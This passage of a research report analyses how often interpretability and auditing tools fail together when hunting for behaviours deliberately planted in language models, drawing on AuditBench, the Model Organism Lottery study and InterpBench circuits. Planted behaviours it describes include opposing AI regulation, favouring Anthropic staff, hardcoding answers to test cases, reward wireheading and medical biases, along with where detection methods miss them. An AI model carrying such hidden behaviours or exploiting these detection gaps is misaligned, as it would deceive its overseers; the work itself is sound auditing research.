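Most tools made Anti-AI Regulation easier to find. On the model trained on documents and then with SFT, the default agent found the behaviour in at most 1 of 16 runs. Activation oracles raised this to 14, scaffolded prefilling to 15 and scaffolded user sampling to 16. Steering with a vector derived from prefilled replies reached only 5. The SAE result differs between published versions of the figures, with 3 successes against the default agent's 0 in one and 8 against 1 in the other. If SAEs made no difference, chance would split the same number of successes at least this far in their favour about 11% of the time in the first version and less than 1% in the second.

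For Contextual Optimism, none of the white-box tools helped, but scaffolded user sampling succeeded in 14 to 16 of 16 runs, depending on the model and the version of the figures. The target wrote some of its user messages as if they came from Anthropic researchers. The investigator noticed this and then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies.

One likely reason for the white-box failures is that SAEs, activation oracles and the logit lens all ran on the same 50 prompts, which are about hidden goals and similar topics. If none of these prompts mentions working at Anthropic, they would not trigger the unusual behaviour, and the model's activations may contain little information about it. The investigator could choose its own prompts for the steering tools, but it would still have needed to think of mentioning Anthropic. Researchers could test this explanation by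 running all the white-box tools on the user messages that revealed the behaviour. If the tools then succeeded, their shared inputs would have caused the joint failure.

Shared inputs don't explain every difference, though. On Anti-AI Regulation, activation oracles did much better than SAEs with the same 50 prompts. The oracles read a different layer and produce sentences instead of feature labels, and either difference could be responsible for the better result.

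### What two separate runs would miss

Because the investigator uses each tool in a separate run, researchers can calculate joint failure rates from the published success rates without matching individual runs. If tool A succeeds in a share $s_{A,i}$ of its runs on model $i$, and tool B in a share $s_{B,i}$, then across $N$ models

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-s_{A,i})(1-s_{B,i})$$

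This is the two-method version of Eckhardt and Lee's calculation, with models in place of inputs.

Suppose that, for document-trained models with SFT, SAEs and activation oracles always fail on Contextual Optimism, and scaffolded user sampling fails on it once in 16 runs. Averaged over the two behaviours above, activation oracles alone fail in 56% of runs. If a separate SAE run is added, both methods fail 55% of the time, or 53% with the higher SAE figure. If scaffolded user sampling is added instead, both fail 3% of the time.

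That last figure equals the failure rate of scaffolded user sampling alone, so adding the activation oracles does not help here. The gain comes from choosing a much more successful tool. Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two behaviours because particular tools made a difference on them, so the percentages do not represent the whole benchmark.

In the March summary's broader comparison, activation oracles beat the default agent on 8 of the 14 behaviours in document-trained models with SFT. Steering based on prefilling beat it on 6, apparently in the same group of models. Both methods helped with Anti-AI Regulation, and neither helped with Contextual Optimism. The two sets of successes must therefore share between one and six behaviours, compared with 3.4 expected if they were independent. Phi, calculated here from these counts, could be anywhere from −0.71 to 0.75. Averages and counts of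 improvements don't show whether the two methods complement or duplicate each other. Narrowing the range requires the success rates for each behaviour.

### Calculating correlations across behaviours

Correlating success rates directly would make the tools look more alike than they are, because every configuration includes ordinary chat, which is enough to find flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion reliably. Suppose two tools always find these three behaviours, and that on the other eleven each succeeds in 40% of runs on average, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across behaviours and no correlation between the tools. Across all fourteen behaviours, their success rates would still have a correlation of 0.46.

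One could subtract the default agent's success rate to measure what each tool adds. But this creates another problem, because both gains then contain the same random error. If the default agent is unlucky on one behaviour, both tools appear to help with it. Let $A$, $B$ and $D$ be the measured success rates for two tools and the default agent. If the tools make no real difference and the three measurements have independent errors of equal variance $v$, then

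$$\text{Corr}(A-D,\;B-D) = \frac{v}{\sqrt{2v \cdot 2v}} = 0.5$$

A correlation of 0.5 between gains could thus come entirely from the baseline. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the 16 default runs into two groups of eight and using a different group as the baseline for each tool. This makes the measurements noisier but removes the shared error.

Random variation between runs, by contrast, lowers the correlation of raw success rates. When the true success rate is 50%, 16 runs give a standard error of 12.5 points. If true success rates averaged 40% and varied by 30 points between models, this noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.50 to about 0.45. This reduction is small compared with the uncertainty from having only 14 behaviours. Correlations should also be calculated separately for the four training groups, because a group that is easy for every tool would raise the overall correlation.

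### When no tool helps much

On the hardest group, the models trained on transcripts and then with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than the default agent, which used chat alone, and no tool gained more than 2.1 percentage points. With 14 models and 16 runs per model, a gain of 2.1 points amounts to fewer than five of the 224 runs.

Chance could easily produce these results even if the tools did no harm. If all 13 configurations were equally good, the default agent would have a 4 in 13 (31%) chance of ranking in the top four, with at least nine tools scoring below it. The results are better evidence that the tools provide little usable information on these models than that they harm the investigation.

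Model diffing compares a changed model with the one it was made from. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two model diffing methods on AuditBench. The first uses singular value decomposition to reduce the change in weights to its largest components. It improved considerably on earlier methods for models trained on documents, but stayed close to the baseline for models trained on transcripts. The second compares the token probabilities of the target and a reference model to find relevant tokens that the target would rarely produce in normal use. It performed about as well as the first.

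Document-trained models may be easier because their training documents describe the behaviour directly. Similarly, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that a model's activations on unrelated web text can reveal the topic of its fine-tuning. But the groups may differ in how strongly they show their behaviours, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

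### One investigator for every tool

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, conducted every investigation. As in Pando, sharing an investigator can strongly correlate the tools' failures, even when their outputs have nothing in common.

Suppose two tools each reveal useful evidence on 80% of behaviours, independently of each other, but the investigator can interpret such evidence for only half of the behaviours, the same half for both tools. Each tool then leads to a correct answer on 40% of behaviours and fails on 60%. Both fail on the half that the investigator can't interpret and on 4% of the other half, so both fail on 52% of behaviours overall. If their failures were independent, this figure would be 36%. The phi coefficient between the tools' failures is 0.67, although their failures to reveal evidence are uncorrelated.

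Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what the investigator concludes the "tool-to-agent gap". They give three reasons for the gap, and each would affect error correlation differently.

Investigators often underuse good tools. They typically tried user sampling only five to ten times before returning to ordinary chat. With prefilling, they often made the target begin with words it would probably have written anyway. When a tool has little influence on a run, the result tends to resemble the default agent's, so if several tools are underused, their failures will seem correlated. Scaffolding reduces this problem by generating many varied inputs in one call.

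Tools can also distract the investigator. Petri, an automated auditing tool, uses another model to hold test conversations and selects the 50 most suspicious. Investigators with access to Petri reliably found the behaviours in its reports but missed others that the default agent would normally find. Petri's starting scenarios mostly concern opportunities for sabotage, which don't closely match AuditBench's behaviours. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to problems they didn't have, and investigators then followed these false leads. Such distractions can add failures on easy behaviours, which makes a tool's errors less similar to those of chat alone without making the tool better.

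The third reason is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than thinking of the right hypothesis. For a model that hardcodes answers to test cases instead of solving the programming problem, SAEs returned a relevant feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never tested for hardcoded answers. If Haiku 4.5 is unlikely to propose this hypothesis whichever tool it has, the same failure will occur with every tool.

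### Separating the evidence from its reader

AuditBench includes two tests that don't involve a multi-turn investigation. In the first, Haiku 4.5 reads a tool's output in a single prompt and makes ten guesses. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is told the hidden behaviour and judges whether each piece of output reveals it or at least points to the right area. A tool passes on a model if at least 10% of its outputs count as strong evidence. The first test removes problems with choosing how to use a tool, and the second also removes the need to come up with a hypothesis.

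*NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* applied both kinds of test to another white-box tool, which translates activations into text. The tool scored zero on the guessing test for Anti-AI Regulation, Contextual Optimism and a behaviour called Reward Wireheading. When the judge knew the answer, the scores rose to 0.16, 0.16 and 0.34, which suggests that some of the tool's output was relevant despite the zeros.

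However, a judge who knows the answer may also see evidence in vague text. One could test this by showing the judge the same outputs but naming the wrong behaviour, such as flattery for a model that opposes AI regulation. If the score stayed near 0.16, the apparent evidence would be worthless. The scores may also be imprecise, because each model had only five runs.

Applying the informed judge to every tool would let researchers compare the correlation between the tools' evidence scores with the correlation between the investigator's successes with those tools. If only the investigator's successes were highly correlated, the investigator would be the likely cause. If both correlations were high, the tools would probably lack evidence about the same behaviours, although a bias in the judge could have the same effect.

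Another approach is to repeat the runs with a different investigator, which works only if the tools stay the same. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* used a setup modelled on AuditBench, but with a new tool and GPT-5 as the investigator. Comparing its results with AuditBench's would not show whether the tool or the investigator caused any difference.

Replacing the investigator would not fully remove Haiku 4.5's influence, because Haiku 4.5 also helps produce several tools' outputs. It filters the SAE features, discarding those it classifies as syntactic or incoherent. It also writes the varied inputs for all three scaffolded tools and conducts Petri's test conversations. If it leaves out a situation, scaffolded prefilling and Petri might both fail to test for it. A complete comparison would therefore replace Haiku 4.5 in each of these roles separately.

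### Whether the planted behaviour is there

Methods can also fail together because a model doesn't clearly show the behaviour listed in its answer key. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each Llama model in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and all 56 models scored higher than the original. So training had an effect, but some behaviours could still be too weak or infrequent for an investigator to notice.

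*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model in which Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the same behaviours. Under criteria set in advance, a model had to show its behaviour in response to more than 50% of the prompts meant to trigger it. The lower end of the 95% interval for the difference between that rate and the original Qwen model's rate also had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 passed.

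A model can fail this test and still have the behaviour. One that shows it on 45% of the trigger prompts would fail, though a good investigator might still find it. The result also concerns the Qwen models, not the 56 Llama models in the main comparison. But it shows how much the answer key could affect the measured correlation. If six of 13 behaviours were impossible to detect, and two tools each had an independent 50% chance of finding each of the other seven, their errors would have a phi of 0.32 across all 13 behaviours and zero across those seven.

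Behaviours that nobody planted cause the opposite problem. AuditBench's models may have inherited undesirable behaviours from the original Llama, and an investigator that reports only these would be marked wrong. Several tools could therefore correctly find the same inherited behaviour and appear to share a failure. Researchers could check for this by running the same investigations on the original Llama. A guess that regularly appears for both the original and an AuditBench model probably describes a behaviour that existed before the planting.

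## One implanted behaviour, many training recipes

AuditBench planted each behaviour in several ways, and some of the resulting models were easier to investigate than others. The models may also have differed in how strongly they showed the behaviour, which would affect every tool's results. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) held the strength of the behaviour roughly constant and varied the training. They planted three harmless behaviours using seven training recipes, then looked for them with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a newer method called the Jacobian lens.

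The first behaviour is a set of eight false beliefs about baking, for example that cakes need a 450°F oven and butter straight from the freezer. Models with the second behaviour favour Italian dishes when a user asks about food, and models with the third bring up submarines in military discussions. The base models are OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. The October 2026 version of the study has 61 trained models, of which 42 cover every combination of behaviour, recipe and base model. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake models with the training data in a different order, and five are OLMo submarine models made from newly generated data.

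### Planting a behaviour during ordinary training

Six of the recipes are post-hoc, meaning they further train a finished chat model. The training data can be transcripts that show the behaviour, documents that express it indirectly, or pairs of replies for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply to the other. Each kind of data gives two recipes, one using it alone and one mixing it with an equal amount of unrelated text.

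The seventh recipe, integrated training, plants the behaviour while the chat model is still being made. OLMo's developers have published its training data, so Szablewski and colleagues could return to the checkpoint before its DPO stage and repeat that stage with modified data. For Italian food, they altered about 1.2% of the 378,301 preference pairs. Where a prompt concerned food, a language model rewrote the preferred reply to include something Italian and left the rejected reply unchanged. For submarines, they added rewritten pairs from other datasets (1.8% of the data), and for cakes, they generated new pairs (2.4%).

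The first attempt swapped the labels on pairs where only the rejected reply showed the behaviour. This works only for behaviours that already occur in the data, and it can reward a reply that was rejected for being unhelpful or unsafe. Gemma's training data is not public, so Gemma was given an extra round of DPO on OLMo's data, and the behaviour was planted in that round.

Integrated training is closer than post-hoc training to how a model might pick up an unintended habit from flaws in its ordinary data. The integrated models train on hundreds of thousands of pairs, nearly all unrelated to the behaviour, while the post-hoc OLMo models train on 224 to 13,504 examples, at least half of which are about the behaviour. But integrated training still changes only one late stage of training, and the researchers inserted the behaviour deliberately.

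### Matching how often the behaviour appears

Szablewski and colleagues measured a behaviour's strength by sampling five replies to each of 400 prompts on its trigger topic and having a language model judge whether each reply showed the behaviour. They used the integrated model's rate as the target, then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training for the other recipes until most came within five percentage points of it. The target was roughly 30% for cakes, 15% for Italian food and over 70% for submarines. The cake models trained on documents fell short by up to 8.5 points.

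Without this step, shared difficulty would be hard to avoid. If one recipe produced models that mentioned submarines in 90% of military discussions and another produced models that did so in 10%, almost any method would do better on the first, so the methods' scores would correlate across recipes. Matching removes this source of correlation within each behaviour, but not between behaviours, whose rates differ widely, so correlations between methods should be calculated separately for each behaviour.

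The match depends on the judge's accuracy. The judge agreed with reference labels about 99% of the time on cakes and submarines but 89% on Italian food. Models with equal rates on the trigger topic can also still differ on other subjects, which most of the interpretability tests use for their prompts. Szablewski and colleagues therefore gave an investigator 120 ordinary replies from each model without naming the behaviour. The submarine models trained on documents revealed too much about the behaviour in these replies, so the main results leave them out.

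Models still occasionally leak their implanted behaviour into replies to unrelated prompts. In an earlier version of the study, this happened in an average of 1.15% of such replies. At that rate, a set of 120 replies has a 75% chance of containing at least one example. The investigator who reads the steered replies also sees ordinary ones, so differences in leakage between recipes could still affect the steering scores.

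### Students that copy the replies

Two models can mention submarines equally often, but one might do so in passing while the other builds its whole answer around them. Szablewski and colleagues used distillation to help separate such differences in behaviour from differences inside the model. They trained a student model on a teacher model's replies to prompts on the trigger topic.

Gemma students learned from OLMo teachers, and OLMo students from Gemma teachers, so each student trained on its teacher's replies without inheriting its weights. If a recipe makes a behaviour easy to find because of how it changes the weights, that advantage should disappear in the students, but if the advantage comes from the replies themselves, the students should tend to inherit it.

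The teachers were the 42 trained models and six ordinary models whose prompts instructed them to show the behaviour. The students never received this instruction. Each teacher had two students, one trained only on its replies about the trigger topic and one also trained on its replies about other subjects, for 96 students in total. The researchers decided when to stop training each student by how often it showed the behaviour on validation prompts. For students of the trained models, this rate had to be within one standard error of the teacher's. For students of the prompted models, the target was the rate of the integrated model with the same behaviour and base model as the teacher. The researchers then excluded eight students of the submarine teachers that had failed the earlier check, and one student that produced incoherent text.

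### Where the methods fail together

Oracle accuracy, the share of verdicts in which a judge accepts the investigator's answer, falls from 41.1% on trained models to 16.3% on their students. Scores for steering and both lenses fall similarly. The researchers matched these students to their teachers, so weaker behaviour on the trigger topic is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

Besides having a teacher, the students differ from the trained models in the format of their training data and in how diluted it is. The students all learned from transcripts, while some of the trained models learned from documents or preference pairs. It would be fairer to compare the students only with the transcript-trained models. Szablewski and colleagues also kept every teacher reply on the trigger topic, whether or not it showed the behaviour, so perhaps three in ten of a cake student's transcripts contained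 a false belief. In the ordinary transcript recipe, every transcript about cakes contained one.

Students of the prompted teachers are an exception, because oracles did particularly well on them. Szablewski and colleagues take this as a sign that distillation alone does not always make a behaviour harder to find. But the prompted teachers showed the behaviour in 1.5% to 12.5% of replies to unrelated prompts, and some of their students' ordinary replies also revealed it.

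Two methods that both score lower on average may not fail on the same models. Suppose both score 25 points lower on students, and their scores are uncorrelated within each group, with a standard deviation of 30 points. Pooling equal numbers of trained models and students would produce a correlation of only 0.15. But when accuracy is very low, joint failures are common whatever the correlation. If another method also failed 83.7% of the time on the students, both would fail together at least 67% of the time.

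Changing only the training data can also lower several scores at once. The five submarine models trained on newly generated data used the same recipes as the originals and showed the behaviour about as often. With every recipe, oracles, steering and the logit lens all did worse on the new models than on the originals. Szablewski and colleagues did not identify which property of the new data caused the drop.

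Oracles and steering do worst, or close to worst, on the integrated models for every behaviour. If the rankings were random, a given recipe would be in the bottom two for all three OLMo behaviours only about 3% of the time (with seven recipes for cakes and Italian food, and five for submarines). Oracles and steering therefore seem to share a weakness on behaviours that a model learns as a small part of broader training.

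### Where their rankings differ

The logit lens does not rank the integrated models consistently low. Among the OLMo models, it ranks the integrated one last of five for submarines, third of seven for cakes and first of seven for Italian food. The table gives each model's score at the best of three layers. The score is the average probability the lens assigns to relevant tokens among its top 100.

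The table includes a fifth method, Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model's run on another prompt and has the model turn it into words. Wang and colleagues used it on the same models in their October 2026 follow-up. Its score is the share of decoded tokens that a judge considers relevant. All figures are percentages.

| Recipe | Cakes: lens | Cakes: Patchscopes | Italian food: lens | Italian food: Patchscopes | Submarines: lens | Submarines: Patchscopes |
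|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 0.20 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 0.03 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Preference pairs only | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 5.5 | 20.8 | 0 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 16.2 | 0.2 |
| Transcripts only | 0.04 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 68.7 | 3.1 |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1 | 25.2 | 0.12 | 0.3 | – | – |
| Documents only | 2.4 | 22.5 | 0.04 | 4.6 | – | – |

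The Spearman correlation between the two methods, calculated for this report, is 0.77 for cakes, −0.02 for Italian food and 0.67 for submarines. The combined correlation is about 0.5, with a rough 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.83. The agreement on cakes comes mostly from the two document-trained models, in which both methods find clear traces.

Counting failures gives a weaker result. If any score below 1% counts as a failure (a threshold chosen for illustration), the lens fails on 10 of the 19 models and Patchscopes on 14. Both fail on eight, compared with 7.4 expected by chance. These figures cover only trained models because Wang and colleagues did not test the students.

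A method's ranking of the recipes can also change with the layer. Between the last two layers of OLMo, the logit lens's rankings correlate at 0.18 for cakes, 0.46 for Italian food and −0.30 for submarines (also calculated here). The submarine model trained only on transcripts scores lowest at the second-to-last layer, with 0.3%, and highest at the last, with 69%. Some of the disagreement between methods may therefore come from the choice of layer. Many of the cake and Italian-food scores are so low that their order could also change by chance.

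The Italian-food exception also depends on the layer. The integrated model ranks first at the middle layer, where its score is highest, but second at the next-to-last layer and sixth at the last. Szablewski and colleagues estimated a noise floor by having the judge for each behaviour score models with the other behaviours, and the middle-layer scores for Italian food did not rise above it. The exception is therefore weak evidence that integrated training makes behaviours easier to detect with the logit lens.

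Differences between recipes are probably not just random variation from training. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models with the data in two other orders, the scores hardly changed. But most methods find little in the cake models, and scores near zero have little room to vary. The choice of base model made more difference. In the earlier version of the study, oracles ranked the recipes similarly on OLMo and Gemma for submarines but not for Italian food, and steering showed the opposite pattern.

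### What the methods share

Steering and both lenses start from the same activation differences. Szablewski and colleagues run a planted model and a reference model on 10,000 conversations and subtract the reference model's activations from the planted model's. For steering, they add a multiple of the difference to the planted model's activations while it writes, using the largest multiple that keeps the text coherent. The lenses convert the differences into tokens. If $\delta_\ell$ is the difference at layer $\ell$ and $U$ is the model's final conversion into token scores, then the lenses compute

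$$\text{logit lens: } U(\delta_\ell) \qquad\qquad \text{Jacobian lens: } U(\bar{J}_\ell\,\delta_\ell)$$

The matrix $\bar{J}_\ell$ describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the last layer, averaged over many inputs. It is meant to correct for the fact that earlier layers may represent information differently from the last layer. At the last layer there is nothing to correct, so $\bar{J}_\ell$ leaves the difference unchanged and the two lenses are identical.

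Some of the agreement between the lenses is therefore built in. On eight of the 19 OLMo models in the table, including all five submarine models, the logit lens scores best at the last layer. If researchers take the best layer for each lens, the Jacobian lens can't score lower than the logit lens on these models, except through variation in the judge's labels. Comparing the lenses only at earlier layers would better test whether they fail independently.

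If the planted behaviour does not appear in the differences, steering and both lenses will miss it. Oracles also receive differences, but from 20 other prompts chosen to be unrelated to the behaviour. The 10,000 conversations used for steering and the lenses were not filtered this way, and some of them probably concern food or war. Steering and the lenses might therefore detect a behaviour that the oracles' prompts would never trigger.

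SAE results suggest that the choice of prompts can matter a great deal. On prompts unrelated to the behaviour, only one of 12 Gemma models scored above the noise floor (0.062 against 0.057). The floor is meant to exclude 95% of chance results, so at least one of 12 would exceed it by luck almost half the time. On prompts about military subjects, all five submarine models exceeded it. Related prompts hardly helped for the Italian food models. An auditor would have to suspect the right topic before choosing such prompts. Szablewski and colleagues dropped SAEs from the main results because the unrelated prompts gave so little signal, which also removed many possible joint failures from the main comparison.

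The methods differ in who interprets their output. For oracles and steering, an investigator who doesn't know the behaviour guesses it, and a judge then marks the guess. For the logit lens, a judge who already knows the behaviour labels the tokens. Oracles and steering could therefore both do badly on integrated models because the investigator misses subtle clues, a problem the logit lens avoids. Giving the logit lens tokens to the same investigator would test this explanation.

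The study also used the language model Gemini 3 Flash to write or rewrite training data, judge how often the behaviours appeared, read the oracles' descriptions and label the logit lens's tokens. Wang and colleagues repeated the oracle and logit-lens tests with GPT-5.4-mini as the investigator and got broadly similar results, so the main patterns for these two methods are less likely to come from a quirk of Gemini.

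### Removing the reference model

A suitable reference model may not exist, so Szablewski and colleagues also ran the oracles and the logit lens on the planted models' own activations. Both generally did worse, and the ranking of the recipes changed. For Italian food, the oracles' accuracy varied greatly between recipes when they were given activation differences, but was roughly the same for all recipes when they were given only the planted models' activations. Much of the apparent effect of the recipe therefore depended on having a suitable model to subtract.

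Without a reference model, the logit lens scored below 0.1% on every OLMo model, compared with 69% on the best submarine model with one. Among the submarine models, the integrated one moved from last place to first when there was no reference model, though the scores were so small and variable that this may be chance. Auditors who lack a reference model can't assume that two methods will agree or disagree as they did in the main comparison.

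The choice of reference model also affects the scores. In the main results, the OLMo reference is the checkpoint before DPO, so the differences between it and the final model include the effects of the whole DPO stage. Szablewski and colleagues also tried a copy of OLMo that had gone through ordinary DPO without the planted behaviour. Oracle and steering scores were often similar with both references, but logit lens scores changed considerably. A poor choice of reference could therefore make the logit lens fail where oracles and steering still work.

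### Whether damage to the model explains the differences

Training that plants a behaviour can also harm a model's other abilities. Wang and colleagues tested whether this harm explains why some of the 19 OLMo models are harder to interpret. They measured general knowledge, the quality of ordinary conversation and whether a judge could distinguish each model's reasoning from the base model's. They compared these measures with the oracle and logit-lens scores, after subtracting each behaviour's average.

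Without a reference model, the logit lens did better on models that had kept more of their abilities. Its scores correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge and 0.61 with conversation quality. For oracles without a reference, the correlations were −0.31 and −0.20, and neither was clearly different from zero. With a reference model, no ability measure predicted either method's scores. Damage to the model therefore seems to affect the logit lens but not the oracles. If general knowledge were the only link between the two methods, their scores without a reference would correlate at about −0.24 (0.76 × −0.31).

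The training objective explains most of the lens result. Models trained with DPO usually kept more of their abilities than models trained on transcripts or documents, and the lens scored higher on them. After controlling for the behaviour, a random DPO model has a higher lens score than a random model from the other group 96% of the time. But the effect may have little practical value because the lens's scores without a reference are so close to zero.

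These findings suggest that realism affects interpretability methods differently. Integrated training, arguably the most realistic recipe, makes the behaviour harder for oracles and steering to find, but Wang and colleagues found that models closer to the original were easier to read with the logit lens. A benchmark that improved realism by using integrated training and keeping models close to the original could lower some methods' scores and raise others'.

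Researchers have added unrelated chat data to training to make planted models more realistic, but this also had inconsistent effects. In the earlier version of the Lottery study, it lowered oracle accuracy in four cases and raised it in two. Wang and colleagues found that the OLMo models trained on mixed transcripts had some of the worst conversation scores. About 36% of the main dataset used for mixing were duplicates, which may have contributed. But when Wang and colleagues trained a new set of models, chat data from other sources also made the models' reasoning less natural.

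The new models have one of three planted medical biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for the young or giving low doses to Asian patients. For training such models, Wang and colleagues recommend DPO without added chat data, followed by a partial return to the original weights:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

For one model with the age bias, setting $q$ to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before, but at 0.6 or below it became too weak to count as planted. Between these values, researchers can recover some of the model's original abilities without losing the bias.

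They then had an auditing agent examine 163 of these models with and without steering, the Jacobian lens or SAE features. All three tools helped it find the race bias, but steering made the age bias harder to find. Among models with the race bias, the bias appeared more often in the written reasoning of those with better medical knowledge (correlation 0.34), and the Jacobian lens surfaced more relevant tokens in them (0.49). Medical knowledge could make these two sources of evidence, one black-box and one white-box, fail together, but by itself it would produce a correlation of only about 0.17 between them. Among models with the gender bias, the lens revealed less about those that kept better conversation skills (−0.40). How well a model has kept its abilities is therefore not a general measure of how hard a case is, even for a single tool.

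## Do the results carry over to naturally trained models?

Researchers count how often two interpretability methods fail together on models with planted mechanisms to learn how far they can trust the methods when they agree about a naturally trained model. But the correlation between two methods' errors depends on the cases tested as well as on the methods, so a correlation measured on planted models may not hold for naturally trained ones.

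### How the mix of cases changes a correlation

Suppose methods A and B each fail on 10% of easy models and 60% of hard ones, and their failures are independent within each kind. The table shows what researchers would measure on testbeds with different shares of hard models.

| Share of hard models | Each method fails | Both fail | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 15% | 4.5% | 0.18 |
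| 40% | 30% | 15% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 55% | 32.5% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 60% | 36% | 0 |

The methods and their failure rates on each kind of model are the same in every row. As the share of hard models grows, phi rises and then falls, while the joint failure rate keeps rising. If ordinary networks were all hard, a testbed with 40% hard models would overstate the correlation (0.29 instead of 0) and understate the joint failure rate (15% instead of 36%).

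Phi can also differ between testbeds even when the methods' overall failure rates are the same. If each method had a 30% chance of failing on every model, it would fail as often as in the third row, but phi would be 0. If A failed on 60% of one kind of model and 10% of another, while B did the reverse, an equal mix of the two kinds would give a phi of −0.27.

Medical researchers face the same problem with diagnostic tests. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) explains that tests tend to miss the same patients if they all detect severe disease more easily than mild disease, but can have negatively dependent errors if they detect different subgroups. Dependence can also differ between sick and healthy people. *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026) examines two ultrasound markers for Down syndrome, a short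 thigh bone and short upper arm bone. The odds of an error in one marker are about 22 times as high when the other is also wrong in unaffected pregnancies, and about 61 times as high in affected ones. In the same way, a correlation between two interpretability methods' misses on planted models gives no information about their false alarms on clean ones.

If researchers know what share $w_g$ of the models they care about belongs to each kind $g$, they can reweight the results from a testbed:

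$$P(\text{both fail}) = \sum_g w_g \, P(\text{both fail} \mid g)$$

The results carry over only if the testbed includes every kind of model and the methods behave the same way on planted and naturally trained models of each kind.

### How closely planted circuits resemble natural ones

Gupta and colleagues compared InterpBench's semi-synthetic models with compiled models and ordinarily trained networks on the same tasks. They ran ACDC on all three at many thresholds, replaced the components it rejected with average activations, and measured the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the ordinary networks' accuracies was 0.80 for the semi-synthetic models and 0.57 for the compiled ones. The semi-synthetic models' weights were also more realistic. For one weight matrix in the "x"-counting model, the KL divergence from the ordinary network's weight distribution was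 0.16 for the semi-synthetic model and 6.87 for the compiled one.

This comparison covers only one method, so it doesn't show whether two methods would make the same errors on an ordinary network. ACDC could also reject different components in two networks and still leave them with similar accuracies. Models trained without the strictness loss resembled ordinary networks slightly more closely, with a correlation of 0.86, though Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a conclusion. If the difference is real, the strictness loss, which makes the answer key reliable, also makes the network less like an ordinary one.

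The models differ more in how much single components matter. In InterpBench's IOI model, swapping one component of the planted circuit changes the answer between 48% and 100% of the time, while swapping any other component almost never does. In GPT-2 small, swapping a component of the circuit that earlier researchers found by hand changes the answer only 2.8% of the time on average. The average for other components is 0.9%, excluding the first MLP, which affects nearly every answer but was not studied by those researchers. Some components outside the circuit matter more than some inside it.

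On InterpBench's main cases, circuit-finding methods tended to make more errors where components had weaker effects, so methods will probably fail together more often on GPT-2. Their errors need not be more correlated, though, because phi can be near zero when cases are equally hard, as in the last row of the table above.

### Circuits that miss a model's mistakes

An ordinary network's mistakes can be used to partly check a proposed circuit, because a circuit that explains how the network chooses an answer should also reproduce its wrong answers. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested circuits this way on GPT-2 small, which chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. They replaced everything outside each circuit with average activations and checked whether the circuit chose the same name as the full model.

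| Circuit | Size | Matches GPT-2 when it is right | Matches GPT-2 when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge pruning | about 260 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |

ACDC's circuit misses 88.2% of GPT-2's mistakes and the hand-found circuit misses 84.8%, so at least 73% of the mistakes must be missed by both. There are only two possible names, so whenever both miss a mistake, the two circuits agree with each other and are wrong about GPT-2. This overlap doesn't show that their errors are correlated, because independent errors would coincide on about 75% of the mistakes. When two methods fail this often, agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right, even if their errors are independent.

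Faithfulness, the usual score, was 0.956 for the hand-found circuit, so it gave little sign of a problem. Earlier work had already shown that faithfulness can misrank circuits in pretrained models.

A shortage of mistakes in the search data does not seem to fully explain why circuits miss them. When Gemma 2 answered difficult science questions, 38% of the search examples were mistakes, but a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. Giving GPT-2's mistakes half of the total weight in ACDC's search raised agreement on them from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

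Another explanation is that many mistakes are close decisions, which any small disturbance can reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong answers with similar margins between the two leading options. With margins matched, Llama 3.1's agreement on right answers to the difficult science questions fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for wrong answers. Different circuits could therefore fail together on these questions simply because the decision is close. On IOI the gap remained after matching, so close decisions can't fully explain it.

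For the hand-found IOI circuit, the researchers traced part of the problem to missing components. Restoring 63 attention-head outputs at particular word positions raised agreement on new mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on right answers by only 0.4 points. Random additions with the same structure reached 41.3% at most. Some of the restored heads carried information about the object in the sentence, whose influence the original circuit left out. When the researchers replaced that information with what the heads would carry for "snack", the circuit returned to the correct name on 107 of the 137 recovered mistakes.

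InterpBench's models make almost no mistakes, so researchers can't run this test on them. They could add mistakes to a testbed by planting a program with a deliberate bug. The answer key would then also cover how the network produces a wrong answer.

### Traces and side effects of planting

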